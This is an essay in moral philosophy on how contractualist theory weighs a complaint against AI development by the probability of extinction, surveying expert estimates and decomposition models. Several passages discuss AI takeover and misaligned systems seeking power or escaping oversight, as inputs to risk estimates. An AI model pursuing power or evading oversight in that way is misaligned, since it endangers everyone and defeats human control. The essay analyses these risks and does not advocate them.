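# Whose estimate of AI extinction risk sets the weight of a complaint in contractualist ethics

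## How contractualists weigh a complaint about a risk

Contractualism is the moral theory that an act is right if one could justify it to each person it affects. T. M. Scanlon gave the theory its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Philosophers sometimes use the word for social-contract theories in general, but in debates about risk it nearly always means Scanlon's version and its descendants. The main rival is utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, however it is distributed.

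Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. If so, anyone alive would have a reason to object to building it. On most versions of contractualism, the strength of that reason depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and expert estimates range from well under one percent to above ninety. Deciding whose estimate should count first requires knowing how probability enters a contractualist argument, and contractualists disagree about that.

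### The test of reasonable rejection

According to the definition reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". A complaint is a person's own reason for rejecting a principle, based on how the principle affects that person. In practice, one takes a principle that would permit the act, finds the person with the strongest complaint against that principle, and compares that complaint with the strongest one anybody would have against each alternative. If one person would lose a finger under a principle, and somebody else would lose a hand under every alternative, the first person cannot reasonably reject the principle.

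Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time. Steuwer (2021) retells Scanlon's standard illustration in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Jones, a worker in a television transmitter room, is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the World Cup broadcast for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. For a utilitarian, the annoyance of enough viewers would outweigh Jones's pain. A contractualist compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, without adding the viewers' complaints together, and finds Jones's stronger every time.

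Scanlon also requires a complaint to rest on a generic reason, one that people have because of their situation described in general terms, whatever their individual tastes. The Stanford entry gives the example of a city that removes hazardous waste after warning everyone to stay indoors. The warnings prompt one contrary resident to climb the barriers for a look, and she would have been safer if the city had said nothing. She still has no good complaint against the policy, because the test draws on "commonly available information about what people have reason to want", and people in general have reason to want control over the dangers they face.

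Generic reasons easily settle how bad death by extinction would be for a person, since practically anyone has a very strong reason to want not to die. They are less help in settling how likely that death is. Likelihood isn't a matter of taste, so it is not obvious that contractualists should disregard a person's opinion about the odds as they would a fondness for climbing barriers.

### Multiplying the harm by its probability

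Many contractualists shrink a complaint in proportion to the chance that the harm will occur. This is discounting, and the formula is short:

weight of a complaint = probability of the harm × size of the loss

Most of the literature shares an example from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A virus will kill one million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child's life, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, independently of what happens to the others. Rüger, a critic of Frick, assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to a life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018).

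Measured against full health, each child's complaint against Vaccine 1 is 1 × 2 = 2, and each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The complaint against the certain injury from Vaccine 1 is two hundred times heavier, so Frick chooses Vaccine 2, although about a thousand children are expected to die. If Vaccine 2 failed one time in five, the two complaints would be equal, and at any higher failure rate the comparison would favor Vaccine 1.

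Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that when a principle exposes one person to several possible harms, that person multiplies each burden by its likelihood and adds up the products. This does not violate the ban on summing across people, because the burdens all belong to the same person.

Frick assesses the vaccines using the ex ante view, which bases complaints on people's prospects before anyone acts. His main argument for this view starts with a doctor who cares only about what is best for one child, Ann. Vaccine 1 gives Ann an expected value of 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99, so the doctor should pick Vaccine 2. The same reasoning holds for each child, even when there are a million of them. The doctor can later tell any child, even one who is dying, that the choice was the best one available for that child at the time. Rüger finds this argument "very seductive"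 but rejects it.

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, reaches the ex ante view through a dilemma. If complaints are based on actual outcomes, contractualists can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create. If they are based only on expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James takes the second option and tries to keep the two distinct by other means. He adds that the relevant risk can depend on the agent's position. The chance of killing somebody on one trip to the store may be too small for a driver to consider, but a regulator who can see the pattern over thousands of trips has to consider it.

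Rüger points out that the probability in Frick's version is epistemic. It reflects what people know, and Frick assumes no indeterminacy in the physical world. We can therefore ask whose knowledge the probability should reflect.

The ex ante view has a problem when someone is certain to be harmed but nobody knows who. Suikkanen discusses a case that Sophia Reibetanz Moreau devised in 1998. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, which is certain to injure exactly one of them. Only you can remove it, but doing so would give you pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia, so each labourer's discounted complaint is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while yours is 1. The ex ante view therefore permits you to leave the mine in place, which seems wrong.

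Rüger sharpens the point with an example in which a villain holds twenty-six hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either kill the one hostage behind ordinary glass or shoot at the other twenty-five, whose glass will crack and disfigure them, leaving each with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is the one behind ordinary glass, contractualists agree that you should spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain fires at the box with ordinary glass and about 9.52 if he fires at the others, so on Frick's view you should let him kill the one. Rüger cannot see how opaque glass could make that difference, and it is hard to see how it could.

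### Scanlon's undiscounted complaint and his change of mind

The alternative is the ex post view, which bases complaints on the harms in an act's possible outcomes. Scanlon held a strong form of it in 1998. In his version, a complaint has the weight of the full harm, however unlikely that harm was, and probability affects only how much care an agent must take to avoid causing it.

Suikkanen reports Scanlon's reason for resisting the ex ante view. His example is a rule that randomly selects a tiny minority for painful and dangerous medical experiments. The experiments advance medicine and benefit nearly everyone, and each person's chance of being selected is minute. If people may discount the harm by that chance, nobody has much of a complaint against the rule, even though experimenting on people against their will is clearly wrong.

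Equally awkwardly, the undiscounted view threatens to rule out almost every useful activity. The Stanford entry describes Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life and dies in an accident that was nobody's fault. His death is a far greater burden than any inconvenience a ban on driving would cause, so he could reject a principle that permits driving. In a large population, almost any useful activity will put somebody in Bob's position. Scanlon appealed to reasonable care to avoid this result. James replies that the appeal fails because the burdens of taking more precautions must still be weighed against a premature death, and they are too light to outweigh it.

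In his *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon departed from his earlier work and argued that contractualists should sometimes take the risk of harm into account ex ante. According to Rüger, he credited an earlier version of Frick's article. Suikkanen counts him as a convert to the ex ante view, which seems a little strong, since Scanlon argued only that contractualists should sometimes assess risk this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him more loosely, among contractualists who favour either the ex ante view or a mixture.

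There are reasons to count both the harms that people end up suffering and the risks they have to live under, as Suikkanen's own proposal does. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if that saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would not let a driver refuse to brake for a pedestrian in plain sight to save five patients on board.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper for a New York University colloquium in October 2025, Scanlon gives up the strict one-against-one comparison of complaints. A ground for rejecting a principle must still be a single person's own reason, but that person must now consider the reasons of everyone on the other side, and those reasons can add up. One stranger on a rock therefore cannot reasonably object when a rescuer saves five on another. Scanlon works this out only for burdens of equal size and says he knows of no satisfactory general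 account of when many lesser burdens outweigh fewer great ones. The revision could affect the combined weight of many complaints about risk, but the paper does not return to discounting and offers no new answer about the probability in each complaint. The closest it comes is a remark that a belief is reasonable when a person has sufficient reason for it given the information available, which concerns belief in general.

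### A fate that everyone shares

So far the two views have disagreed because one person's bad luck was another person's escape. Extinction is different, as a case from Steuwer shows. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and each way of averting the disaster has a side effect. Under one option, Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, loses his leg. The others endanger forty million Californians. In Wheel, a roulette wheel in the sky kills exactly one of them at random. In Guns, a separate gun above each Californian has a one in forty million chance of firing. In Gas, the authorities release a gas that has a one in forty million chance of turning toxic and killing every Californian.

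Ex ante contractualists look at people with a determinate identity, such as a resident whom one could name. Ex post contractualists can look instead at "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be. Steuwer argues that they should then discount that character's complaint by the chance that nobody fills the role. The three cases look like this:

| Case | Chance of death for a named Californian | For "the worst-off" | For "the second worst-off" | Expected deaths |
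|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | certain | none | 1 |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 63% | 26% | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

How one describes the victims matters a great deal in the first two rows but not at all in Gas. If the gas turns toxic, everyone in California dies; if it stays harmless, nobody does. The named resident and the worst-off resident therefore have the same complaint, the loss of a life multiplied by a one-in-forty-million chance. Steuwer uses Gas to argue against ex post contractualists, as a step towards defending objective chance as the right measure of risk.

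Suppose the risk comes not from the gas but from an AI system that might kill everyone, where *p* is the probability and *L* is the loss to a person. The complaint is then *p* × *L*, both for a person whom one can name and for whoever would be worst off. A child loses more years than a pensioner, so *L* varies, but the two descriptions still agree. Nobody seriously disputes that *L* is enormous, but *p* remains open. Steuwer concludes that an ex post contractualist should accept the gas, because a probability of one in forty million makes even a complaint about death trivial, but at one in ten the complaint would be far from trivial.

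This result holds only if we discount complaints to some extent by the probability of harm. A contractualist who kept to Scanlon's 1998 position would give the complaint against extinction its full weight whether the probability was one in a billion or nine in ten, and the experts' disagreement would affect only how much care the builders owe. That position has the drawback shown by the example of Bob and the cars. Reibetanz Moreau's more moderate view gives a complaint its full weight only when someone is certain to suffer the harm. Extinction from AI is not certain, so on her view too the complaint depends on people's prospects. Steuwer doubts that certainty can matter so much, because a coin toss that is sure to hurt one of two people stops being a sure harm once we remember that the coin could land on its edge.

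The simplification covers only the danger, and the benefits of advanced AI may be spread very unevenly. The Stanford entry gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern technology but lives under a flight path, so air travel exposes him to a small chance of death and brings him no gain. A contractualist can answer that Jeb benefits from a broader principle that leaves everybody free to pursue their own way of life at small risk to others. How far that answer applies to AI depends on whether the risk is small, and therefore on *p*.

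*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated for the harm they eventually suffer. At least this objection to the ex ante view loses its force when the harm is extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

### Hidden conflicts and statistical losses

Two recent arguments might seem to challenge this result. One is in a 2026 conference abstract by Ossenkopp. *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* compares two vaccination programmes for a population in which everyone will otherwise catch a disease and lose a finger. In one programme, the vaccine carries a small independent risk of death for each person, and vaccinating everyone seems right. In the other, it kills only the ten inhabitants who carry a certain gene, and nobody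 knows who they are. If the population is large enough, each person's prospects again favour the vaccine, but many people find it implausible that everyone should be vaccinated. Ossenkopp argues that the second programme contains a conflict of interest between the ten and the rest, which epistemic ex ante contractualism, the version Frick defends, does not address. He offers a revised version that takes account of how one person's outcome depends on another's.

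The diagnosis is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to the complaint about extinction, because if everyone dies or nobody does, no hidden group survives at the expense of another. There could still be a hidden conflict over the benefits. Suppose faster AI development would produce a cure for some people who are already ill without knowing it. They would have a much stronger complaint against delay than we would infer from their present prospects. A hidden conflict would also arise if a catastrophe spared a few people.

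The other argument concerns a principle Steuwer calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Under this principle, we should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the losses spread over the possible outcomes. Wheel, Guns and Gas each have one expected death, so anyone who accepts the principle and thinks Wheel is wrong because a person is sure to die must also think Gas is wrong.

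This would matter a great deal for AI. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so the difference between low and high estimates might hardly affect the verdict. Steuwer replies that one can reach this conclusion only by adding up a vast number of heavily discounted complaints, and that anyone who does this in Gas has no good reason to refuse to add up the viewers' complaints against Jones. Scanlon's 2025 revision may leave slightly more room for the argument, since he now lets reasons on one side add up, but only where they are relevant to the decision, and he has no general account of relevance.

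Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, rejects the principle on different grounds. Suppose you must either point a revolver with one round in its six chambers at somebody and pull the trigger once, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska argues that you must destroy the box, because contractualism requires us to justify our acts to actual people. If you pull the trigger and the box was empty, you have endangered a real person for nobody's sake. So the reasons of people who certainly exist take priority over those of people who may not, at least when the burdens are equal.

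The view still seems to imply that you should destroy the box even if it might contain a hundred people, which is uncomfortable. Zameska blames this on contractualists' general refusal to add up harms. That explanation is fair, but a reader who finds the verdict intolerable may well conclude that contractualists are wrong to refuse.

Zameska's priority doesn't rank any of the eight billion people now alive above the others, because all of them certainly exist. It applies to later generations, whose existence depends on whether extinction happens. When their reasons conflict with equally heavy reasons of living people, Zameska would favor the living. Contractualists who give future people more standing will recognize more complaints against extinction, but a living person's complaint is the same on either view, and its weight still depends on *p*.

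## What the experts' estimates measure and how far apart they are

The *p* in a living person's complaint against AI is the chance that AI will kill that person along with everyone else, given that developers go ahead as the principle in question allows. Published estimates seldom measure exactly this. Many include a permanent loss of human control as well as death. Some extend thousands of years ahead, although an extinction in the year 3000 would take nothing from anyone now alive. Most also don't assume that development goes ahead, so a forecaster who expected a worldwide ban could give a tiny figure while believing that unrestricted development would probably be fatal.

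### The figures from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a recent wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. It asked for separate estimates under slow progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 under slow progress, and 1, 5 and 10 percent under rapid progress.

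These estimates put limits on a person's risk of death, though none of them is an estimate of extinction. If the catastrophe killed a random tenth of humanity, a 10 percent chance of it would give each person about a 1 percent chance of dying. If it always killed everyone, each person's chance would be the full 10 percent. Someone who accepted the panel's figure could therefore still put each person's risk anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent.

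People who work on the problem give much higher numbers. In February 2026, ahead of a summit on existential security, organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with a range of 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction alone below 10 percent and considered disempowerment the larger danger. The summit was for people who already worried about such risks, so the high median is not surprising.

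A third set of experts took part in a study by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. The study counts a loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to LEAP's figures and is of little use for setting *p*.

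Forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus measure something closer to what a contractualist needs. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users estimated a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

### How much disagreement is left when the question is the same

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and many people still quote the results. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings of the question. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After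 a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for this wording. The other two wordings were narrower, one covering only the next hundred years and the other only a failure to control AI. One of these two got a median of 10 percent, although a narrower risk cannot be likelier than the broader risk that includes it. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the numbers are evidently rough.

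AI Impacts' *FAQ* concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in the FAQ that it would publish the results later.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction alone. Hadshar reports that 169 forecasters took part between June and October, deliberating in four stages. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the range of their estimates for extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert said 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent, and three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1 percent or less. Among superforecasters who gave a figure above zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.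 Few participants changed their minds, even though they had months to persuade one another and money at stake.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. To check whether the two sides meant different things by "existential catastrophe", the organisers also asked for the chance that more than 60 percent of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent in the sceptical group. The gap shrank from about 167-fold to a still large 32-fold, perhaps because the second question also covered other causes, such as nuclear war.

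The table compares the effect of changing the question with the effect of changing who answers it.

| What differs | Shared question | Lower answer | Higher answer | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Harm from AI by 2050, LEAP experts | 5%: over a tenth of humanity dies (rapid progress) | 62%: 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (no scenario) | 12 | Forecasting Research Institute |
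| Horizon | Over a tenth of humanity dies, rapid progress, LEAP experts | 1%: by 2030 | 10%: by 2100 | 10 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Condition | Over a tenth of humanity dies by 2100, LEAP experts | 2%: slow progress | 10%: rapid progress | 5 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Type of forecaster | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38%: median superforecaster | 3%: median AI expert | 8 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
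| Individual | Extinction from AI by 2100, AI experts | 0.25%: 25th percentile | 12%: 75th percentile | 48 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Outlook | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12%: sceptical group | 20%: concerned group | 167 | Forecasting Research Institute |

In these comparisons, changing the event, time horizon or condition changes the estimate by a factor of five to twelve, and asking AI experts instead of superforecasters changes it by a factor of eight. The gaps between individual experts and between the two opposed groups are much larger. The gap in the last row is larger than is typical, since the institute chose participants because they disagreed. But the row above it covers only the middle half of a single group of experts, and the estimates there still differ by a factor of 48. A person's discounted complaint would be 48 times heavier on the higher of those estimates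 than on the lower.

Individual experts are also uncertain. In the first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts across all their questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Statements from individual researchers

The best-known pessimists are Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) called self-explanatory. Their claim is about what happens if somebody builds superhuman AI, and it leaves open how likely anyone is to build it. The probability of extinction if it is built is the right one for a complaint against a principle that permits building it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects figures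 from other sources, lists Yudkowsky above 95 percent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. But many of the people on its list gave no time frame, and they did not all mean the same thing by "doom".

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a more detailed answer in an online discussion of the 2026 summit survey. He put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He also mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, who guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, on average, and would cause extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these figures imply roughly a 9 percent chance of extinction and a 17.5 percent chance of death for a typical person alive today. The second figure is the better measure of that person's complaint, because death is just as bad for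 her if others survive. But because some people would survive in some of these futures, a named person and "the worst-off person" have different prospects, unlike in Steuwer's Gas case.

Other researchers who take the danger seriously are less pessimistic. The philosopher William MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives 1 to 40 percent as an example. One critic of Soares and Yudkowsky's thesis puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent.

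Firm low estimates are harder to find, partly because many sceptics distrust the exercise. The philosopher David Thorstad, when pressed in 2021, gave 0.00002 percent by 2070. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has declined to name a figure but considers extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer an estimate either, but they remark that 15 percent is about a thousand times what they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which suggests a figure near 0.015 percent.

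### Multiplying the ways of failing to survive

Some estimates are simply hunches. Others come from breaking the question into parts, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, do this especially clearly. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive. Science might hit a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful (technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying us (alignment), or we might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

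P(destruction) = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*)

Each letter stands for the chance that one way of surviving works, given that the ones before it have failed. Cappelen and colleagues run the calculation for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
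| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist rates each way of surviving nine times as likely as the pessimist does. After four multiplications, the pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. This explains much of how experts can end up so far apart without disagreeing wildly about any one thing, as long as their smaller disagreements point the same way.

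Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and argue for a risk of at least 5 percent. If you believe a plateau of either kind is 80 percent likely, you give extremely powerful AI a 20 percent chance of arriving. To keep the risk of destruction below 5 percent, you must then be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will work.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's figure cannot be used directly in a complaint, because it covers a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. One of their main reasons for doubting oversight is that small risks accumulate, so the long period matters particularly there. A risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 95 percent over three thousand years but about 8 percent over eighty. A child born today could accept their argument about the distant future and still have a fairly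 modest complaint about her own death.

The inputs are also disputed. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to have goals that conflict with ours and to seek power. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that this gives no strong reason to doubt the alignment story. Nation-states also have long-term goals that conflict with many people's interests, and we do not conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Svarc adds that even if power is useful for almost any goal, an AI might not pursue it to the point of destroying us, because it might also want to avoid violent conflict or defer to people. If Svarc persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the chance of alignment from 50 to 90 percent, the risk of destruction would drop from 6.25 to 1.25 percent.

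*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that using a single multiplication for every case hides important differences between mechanisms. It separates permanent disasters that follow an AI-caused catastrophe from those that happen without one, such as a gradual loss of human power, and adds the two probabilities. The result also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities, because adding a fifth way of surviving with a 50% chance of success would halve everybody's estimate.

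The estimate in the blog post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* depends heavily on its final adjustment. The author assigns probabilities to eleven claims that would each block the path to doom, and gets a 42.22 percent chance of doom. The same procedure gave 37.5 percent a year earlier, so the author's underlying opinion had barely changed. But the final estimate rose from 3.38 to 17.42 percent, mostly because the author changed how far to discount the result for outside considerations. The new estimate gives 60 percent of the weight to superforecasters, whose median was 0.88 percent by 2050. That median is for a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, which isn't the same event as doom. The author also admits that the weight is largely arbitrary, so the estimate is less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

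### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that governments should ignore estimates of AI extinction risk. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or with a trustworthy model of how the event comes about. Car insurers have past cases, and astronomers who study asteroid impacts have some of both. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so they can rely only on their own judgment. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasoning behind the 2022 tournament forecasts, they found the kind of speculation that anyone might engage in.

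Narayanan and Kapoor show that track records, which we often use to decide whose judgment to trust, don't help with very small probabilities. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who knows the same probabilities but never gives an answer below 1 percent. The rival overestimates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. Even so, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and turns out to be wrong, so a forecaster who is unsure has an incentive to give a higher estimate.

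Their political argument is that a liberal state may restrict people's freedom only with a justification that reasonable people cannot dismiss. This closely resembles Scanlon's test, but they place the burden of proof only on those who want to restrict AI, whereas a contractualist also has to justify unrestricted development to the people it endangers. It is unclear why AI builders may rely on a low estimate of the risk just because nobody can defend a high one to every reasonable person.

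In a later essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also addressed the risk itself. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that human control can keep it safe even without alignment, and that policymakers can set "speculative" risks apart and give them less priority. The last claim would settle the contractualist's problem by largely discounting the complaint about extinction. But a speculative risk is one we know little about, and it may not be small.

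Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and likewise found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when catastrophe would strike. They would rather examine the social and technical conditions that any such catastrophe would require.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and readers will interpret that word very differently. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, points to its forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on February 24, 2022. The site's users put the chance at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on February 11, when some commentators still denied that an invasion would happen.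 The example shows that a crowd can make sense of confusing evidence about an unusual event. But wars are far more common than extinctions, and troops were already gathering at the border.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if the estimates are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to support the essay's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to distrust any particular figure, but these are not reasons to prefer a low *p* to a high one.

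### Selection effects and forecasting skill

Critics need evidence of bias to show that the figures are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who fear it are more likely to join the safety community or take up forecasting. The 2026 study of a public event at Harvard University shows how strong self-selection can be. The event's audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey question, and their median response was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers.

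The 2023 survey is more reliable. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, so the sample may be biased, but the invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts also found a median of 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a surplus of worried specialists cannot have produced the overall median of 5 percent.

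Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many had had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned, which AI Impacts' result would not lead one to expect. Field thinks this gap in knowledge significantly influences people's estimates. The influence could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

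How a question is asked can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. In the research around the 2022 tournament, members of the public first gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100. When researchers asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median was one in 30 million. AI Impacts doubts that the question format explains its own results, because a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally have entered 0 or 1 than 5. That argument is reasonable for the median, but it offers little help in deciding between 0.01 percent and 1 percent.

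The experts' forecasting record so far gives a contractualist no reason to take *p* from the concerned camp rather than the sceptical one. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the tournament's short-term forecasts against events. Among the experts, the institute found no meaningful relationship between accuracy and long-term estimates of risk, and the concerned and the sceptical had made very similar short-term predictions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025. Their extinction estimates date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and any that relied on slow progress now look too low. But a superforecaster who was wrong about how fast AI would improve could still be right that it won't kill us.

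## When the disagreement changes the verdict

The experts may never agree on *p*, but a contractualist can often reach a verdict without knowing its exact value. She needs to know only whether *p* is above or below the break-even probability, the extinction probability at which the strongest complaint against building advanced AI equals the strongest complaint against holding back. Two experts whose estimates fall on the same side of it should reach the same verdict, even if those estimates are far apart.

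### The risk that development adds

A principle that permits only one more training run by one company adds almost nothing to anybody's risk, and the same is true of a principle that permits the next run. Like James's regulator, a contractualist has to look at the pattern, and so should test a principle that permits the whole course of development, by every developer, up to and beyond superhuman AI. A company then can't argue that its rivals would go ahead anyway, because the principle covers them too.

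*p* is the extinction risk that whole course adds. If someone's chance of dying along with everyone else is 7 percent under unrestricted development and 2 percent under restraint, *p* is 5 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute compared slow with rapid progress partly to isolate a difference of this kind. The gap of 8 percentage points by 2100 gives some idea of how much can depend on the course of development, but it isn't a value for *p* because the question was not about extinction.

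Restraint might also do little to reduce the danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. It could push the work into military or covert programmes, or let computer hardware improve so much that AI leaps ahead once the pause ends. He also expects superintelligence to protect people against other threats, such as new bioweapons. Someone who thinks AI is 30 percent likely to kill everyone, but that a ban would reduce the total risk of extinction only to 25 percent, should put *p* at 5 percent.

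### Ann and Ben

Ann and Ben are two invented people. Ann is healthy, would lose 40 years of life to extinction, and has nothing to gain from faster AI. Ben has a disease that will kill him soon unless somebody finds a cure, which would give him another 20 years. Faster AI might find one. The chance that delaying AI would deprive Ben of a cure is *q*, assumed to be 20 percent for now.

Ann's complaint against development weighs *p* × 40 years. Ben's complaint against delay weighs 0.2 × 20 = 4 years. The two are equal at the break-even probability, *p*\*:

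*p*\* = *q* × 20 / 40 = 10%

The table applies this to five estimates from across the range that experts have given.

| Estimate of *p* | Ann's complaint | Ben's complaint | Heavier complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 years | 4 years | Ben's |
| 1% | 0.4 years | 4 years | Ben's |
| 5% | 2 years | 4 years | Ben's |
| 20% | 8 years | 4 years | Ann's |
| 90% | 36 years | 4 years | Ann's |

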